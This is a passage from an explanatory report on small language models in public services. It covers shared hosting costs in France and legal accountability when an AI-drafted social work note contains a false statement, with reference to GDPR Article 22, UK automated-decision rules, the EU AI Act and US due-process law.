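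From 2023 to 2025, DINUM, the central digital directorate that is supposed to provide shared tools, committed €8.7 million to AI. The employment service France Travail spent €18.7 million, more than twice as much. Ministries spent about €26.2 million, not counting the defence ministry's AI agency. These sums cover AI of many kinds, not just language models.

The inspectors also report that eight shared graphics processors cost about €300,000 a year and can serve the equivalent of 10,000 active users. Since only about one person in ten uses such a service actively, nearly 100,000 staff could have access at about €3 each a year. The figures come from the contract for the state's chat assistant, which ran on a contractor's hardware. Choosing a cloud with the state's SecNumCloud security qualification often adds 20% to 40% to the cost.

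They recommend a multi-year plan for sharing processors, hosting and common software. DINUM would run it for central government, and the social security directorate for social security bodies. They also favour small models for simple tasks, and suggest checking whether an older technology, such as rule-based software, would do the job for less.

### What a small charity or council can do

Small organisations would gain most from sharing infrastructure, but the French plan offers them the least. Seventy-three percent of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have no AI project, and local authorities name tight budgets as a major obstacle. The inspectors propose only that the government consider offering small organisations services based on the shared infrastructure.

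Small bodies can also pool resources themselves. If ten charities with 2,000 outputs each shared the workstation in the example and paid for twice as much technical support, their computing cost per output would fall from about €3 to €0.55. They would need strict permissions to stop staff at one charity from opening another's files.

A management centre in Haute-Savoie checks 30,000 to 40,000 personnel orders a year for the area's local authorities, and uses AI to analyse them first. Cunéo and colleagues report that this freed 20% of the team's time, which the team now spends advising the authorities. They don't specify where the model runs or how many errors the team catches. A single village would not have enough orders to justify such a system.

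A charity can test whether a small model is worth using before it buys anything. An adviser could run one on a laptop she already has and try it on 50 questions from closed cases. She would time how long she takes to check and correct each answer, while a colleague answers the same questions without the model and records the time. An expert can then mark both sets of answers, since a faster answer may also be a worse one. If checking takes about as long as working unaided and the answers are no better, buying a faster machine won't help.

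## Who is answerable when a checked output is wrong?

Suppose a mother in England tells her social worker that she is tired of all this, meaning the paperwork. A small model on the council's own server drafts a note of the visit, which includes a statement that she has had suicidal thoughts. The social worker spends two minutes on the draft and approves it. Eight months later, the council decides that the mother may see her children only under supervision, and cites the note in its reasons. By then the recording of the visit is gone, because the software deleted it after 30 days.

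The mother can ask the council for a copy of her file, which it must normally provide within a month, and then ask it to correct the note. UK and EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, whoever or whatever wrote it. Whether she mentioned suicide is a question of fact, so a correction is easier to win than if she were disputing an opinion. But if the council can't establish who is right, it may add her objection to the file and leave the note in place.

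If the case reaches a family court, the judge will hear both accounts. Courts tend to give weight to a note made on the day, though in this case the software generated the wording.

The mother can also claim compensation from the council for financial loss or distress. If she shows that a breach of data protection law harmed her, the council is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. That would be hard, because the council chose the software, set the social worker's caseload and let the recording expire. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has warned that organisations remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

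The social worker is unlikely to pay damages herself, because an employer is normally liable for mistakes its staff make at work. She could still face disciplinary action, or an investigation by her professional regulator that ends her career.

The mother's weakest claim is against the model's maker. Licences for free models usually disclaim all liability. If the council had bought a hosted tool, it might recover some of its costs from the supplier, but the mother has no contract with either company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. A parent who loses time with her children, or a claimant who loses a benefit, would get nothing under it unless the loss made her ill. The directive also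 exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, and it doesn't bind the UK.

### When an approved draft counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

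A caseworker's signature might not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have made a decision, and it couldn't have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

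After SCHUFA, a court could well treat a model's recommendation to stop a benefit claim as the decision itself if a caseworker approves it without opening the file. The ruling concerned a probability, so it is less clear how it applies to a written draft that mixes facts, reasons and a suggested outcome.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether a caseworker checked the model's recommendations. If the model is right 95% of the time, a careful caseworker who catches every error approves 190 of 200 recommendations, while one who never looks approves all 200. The agency therefore needs evidence of what the caseworker examined. The ICO took this view under the old British rules, which matched the EU's. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't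 show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Those reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated.

Article 22 would probably not have helped the mother even if she lived in the EU, because the rules on automated decisions apply to the decision itself and not to every statement behind it. Drafting a note about her was not a decision, and the people who restricted her contact also weighed other evidence, although the false sentence may have changed their decision. She would have to rely on the duty of accuracy instead.

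The text of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

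### The British test of meaningful human involvement

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An agency that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them give their side and contest the decision, and have a human review it if they ask.

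Stricter limits apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An agency then needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. Care and disability files contain a lot of health information, so these limits will often apply in social services.

These rules do not apply to a decision if a person takes a meaningful part in it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says that for this involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should weigh the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer should do this for every decision before it affects the person concerned, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

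The ICO also rejects spot checks as a form of human involvement, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. An agency can use random sampling to measure a model's errors, but the sample doesn't take the other decisions outside the rules on automated decision-making. Appeals don't either, because the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision, from human intervention, which is a review afterwards.

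The test is about the reviewer's role, not how often she is right. The Los Angeles caseworkers who followed so many wrong suggestions had full authority to reject them. An agency could therefore meet every criterion on the ICO's list and still send out many wrong decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

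Police and probation work falls under a parallel law for law enforcement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, also uses the phrase "no meaningful human involvement", but counts a legal effect only if it is adverse.

The statute is in force, but the guidance isn't final. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, and Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that it was collecting evidence for the code until late November. Arnold & Porter (2026), in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, expects courts will have to take the finished code into account. Until then, an agency that follows the draft guidance closely has a good argument that it acted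 reasonably, but the argument isn't guaranteed to succeed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The list doesn't name child protection, so software that only writes up home visits probably isn't high-risk, though software that assesses whether a family qualifies for support probably is.

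An exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment without materially influencing the result. Copying an income figure from a payslip might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour, health or finances. A summary tool could lose the exemption if staff began asking the model how reliable a claimant seems.

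Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

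Ben Green's objection to oversight policies applies here too. Article 14 enables a caseworker to reject a wrong output, and Article 26 requires her employer to train her to do so, but neither specifies what share of errors she must catch.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

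| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to train staff in using AI |
| 27 July 2026 | A weaker version of the training duty |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including benefits eligibility (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

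The last date gives agencies a long grace period. A benefits office that starts using an eligibility tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the tool's design before then. Replacing the underlying model would plausibly count as a significant change, while adding a glossary to the prompt probably wouldn't. This gives the office a reason to keep an old model even if a newer one makes fewer mistakes.

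The weaker training duty already applies to every organisation that uses AI at work, whatever the risk. Each organisation must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The 2026 regulation also lets deployers process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That should make it easier for an agency to find out whether its model makes more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others.

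### What local hosting changes

An agency that uses a cloud service depends on its contract for logs, documentation and notice of changes to the model. Cunéo and colleagues, the French government inspectors, want public contracts to require documentation and traceability, and recommend standard clauses that set out the supplier's responsibilities. An agency that hosts its own model needs fewer such terms because it holds the logs and decides when to update the model, but it alone is responsible if the logs are missing.

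Under the AI Act, a public body may also take on the maker's duties. The Act's term for the maker is "provider", which includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A council that buys a finished eligibility tool is a deployer. But if its staff instead connect a downloaded model to a search index and write a prompt for assessing claims, the council has built the system and is probably its provider, even though it did not change the model's parameters. It would then have to manage risks, test accuracy, write technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

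An agency can also become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. If managers tell staff to rank benefit claims with the office chat assistant, the agency may have become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't installed anything.

The Act regulates general-purpose models as well as the systems built on them, so fine-tuning has to be considered under both sets of rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, whoever fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally becomes its new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A few hours on one graphics card uses far less than that. But the same fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, for example if it changed how the system assesses claims.

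Annex III doesn't mention parameters, so a benefits system is subject to the same duties whether its model has 4 billion parameters or a trillion. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems also doesn't cover high-risk uses. A charity that installs a free model to assess claims on a council's behalf could therefore face obligations that it has no staff to meet, which is a strong reason to use such a tool only for drafting and search.

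### Rules for public benefits in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its main protection for people who lose a benefit is the right to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments, and SNAP households have a right to notice and a fair hearing. A client can use these rights whether the caseworker approved a wrong AI recommendation or made the mistake unaided.

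Agencies can also owe damages. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's supreme court allowed the victims to sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. The system wasn't a language model, but the court's reasoning didn't depend on the type of software.

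Since April 2026, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum has required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, train the people who oversee it and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies that don't meet these requirements must stop using the AI unless they obtain a waiver. Neither the memorandum nor the federal health department's risk tiers bind the states. Federal law is firmer on SNAP, requiring public employees hired under merit rules to decide who qualifies.

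State laws vary. Since February 2024, Connecticut has required its agencies to assess an AI system's impact before introducing it. Since January 2026, Texas has required government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. California health plans can't let AI decide to refuse care as medically unnecessary; only a doctor or another qualified clinician may do that. President Trump's December 2025 order calls for a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on how state governments buy and use AI.

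### Should the social worker carry the blame?

Professional rules already make the social worker responsible for the note. Social Work England, the regulator, requires practitioners to keep accurate records that document how they reach decisions. Under the American code of ethics, social workers should take reasonable steps to make records accurate. Neither rule makes an exception for text drafted by software.

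Social workers know they are accountable for their use of AI tools, but many feel unprepared for this responsibility. According to Information for Practice's summary, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute's British study found that they carry full accountability despite a lack of training and guidance. Professional Social Work Magazine quotes the institute's warning that inaccurate AI notes could bring them "professional or legal repercussions". In Eichler's *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (2026), the researchers add that social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

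The objection is strongest for faults that no individual could see, such as a bias that shows up only across hundreds of notes or a weekend update that made the model worse. If the agency disciplines a social worker for such an error, it punishes the person with the least power to prevent it and learns nothing about the system.

Still, removing her responsibility altogether would be a mistake. In the example, she was the only person who heard what the mother said, and she could have noticed the invented sentence in time. A professional who knows she won't answer for a record has less reason to read it carefully.

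A fairer rule would hold her responsible only for errors a competent colleague could have found with the same time, training and evidence. She would have to explain why she missed a statement about suicide in a conversation she took part in. If the council gave her two minutes to check an hour's conversation, it would have to explain why. The council alone would be answerable for bias across many notes, for bad updates and for deleting the recording.

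The law partly supports this division. Under both the ICO's draft criteria and Article 26, the organisation should provide the training and authority a reviewer needs. In 2019 the ICO also advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. But none of this gives a social worker an automatic defence before her regulator. Her employer could help by promising in writing not to discipline staff for errors that its checking procedure couldn't have revealed, and by letting them record when they lacked time to follow the procedure.

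### Records that show who checked what

The council must be able to reconstruct what happened to divide responsibility in this way. The final note and the social worker's name aren't enough, because they would look the same whether she invented the sentence, missed it or never opened the draft.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The model's draft, the approved text and every change between them | Whether the software or a person introduced the error |
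| The checker's name, when she opened and approved the draft, and which sources she opened | Whether anyone could have checked it properly |
| The recording or transcript, or the passages the search retrieved | What the checker could have compared with the draft |
| The exact model file, its settings, the prompt and the software version | Which system produced the error, and who last changed it |
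| The checking policy, the worker's training and her caseload that day | What the agency gave her to work with |
| Every later report or decision that used the statement | Where a correction has to go |

The review times in these records need careful interpretation, because a draft left open for 40 minutes may have been on screen while the social worker was at lunch, and two minutes may be enough to check a three-line note. If managers treat review time as a target, the recorded times will rise but the checking will not improve.

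The record of who received the data is easy to overlook. If the council corrects the mother's note but not the court report that copied it, the false statement remains in the report. European and British law normally requires an organisation to pass a correction on to everyone it gave the data to, which it can do only if it knows who they are.

If the model is hosted locally, the council can also generate the note again from the same model file, prompt and transcript. It should do this many times, perhaps 50, because the software picks words partly at random. If the suicidal thoughts appear in ten of the drafts, the model is the likely source, and other families' notes may contain similar inventions. If they never appear, that is weaker evidence that the error came from elsewhere, because the original draft could have been a rare failure. A council using a cloud model may be unable to run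 this test because the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been too short here, since the mother learned of the note after eight months. A council could keep the full trail until the case has closed and any appeal or complaint deadline has passed. It could then delete the recording and drafts and keep only the names, dates and versions, since data protection law doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

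An agency can't log the use of a tool it doesn't know about. Cunéo and colleagues cite a 2025 French study in which 40% of local authority staff used AI without permission. If the social worker had used a personal chatbot account, the council would have seen only the finished text, under her name.

An agency can test its records before a dispute arises. Once a quarter, someone outside the team could pick an approved note at random and try to find out within an hour what the model wrote, who checked it, what they checked it against, and where the text went next.
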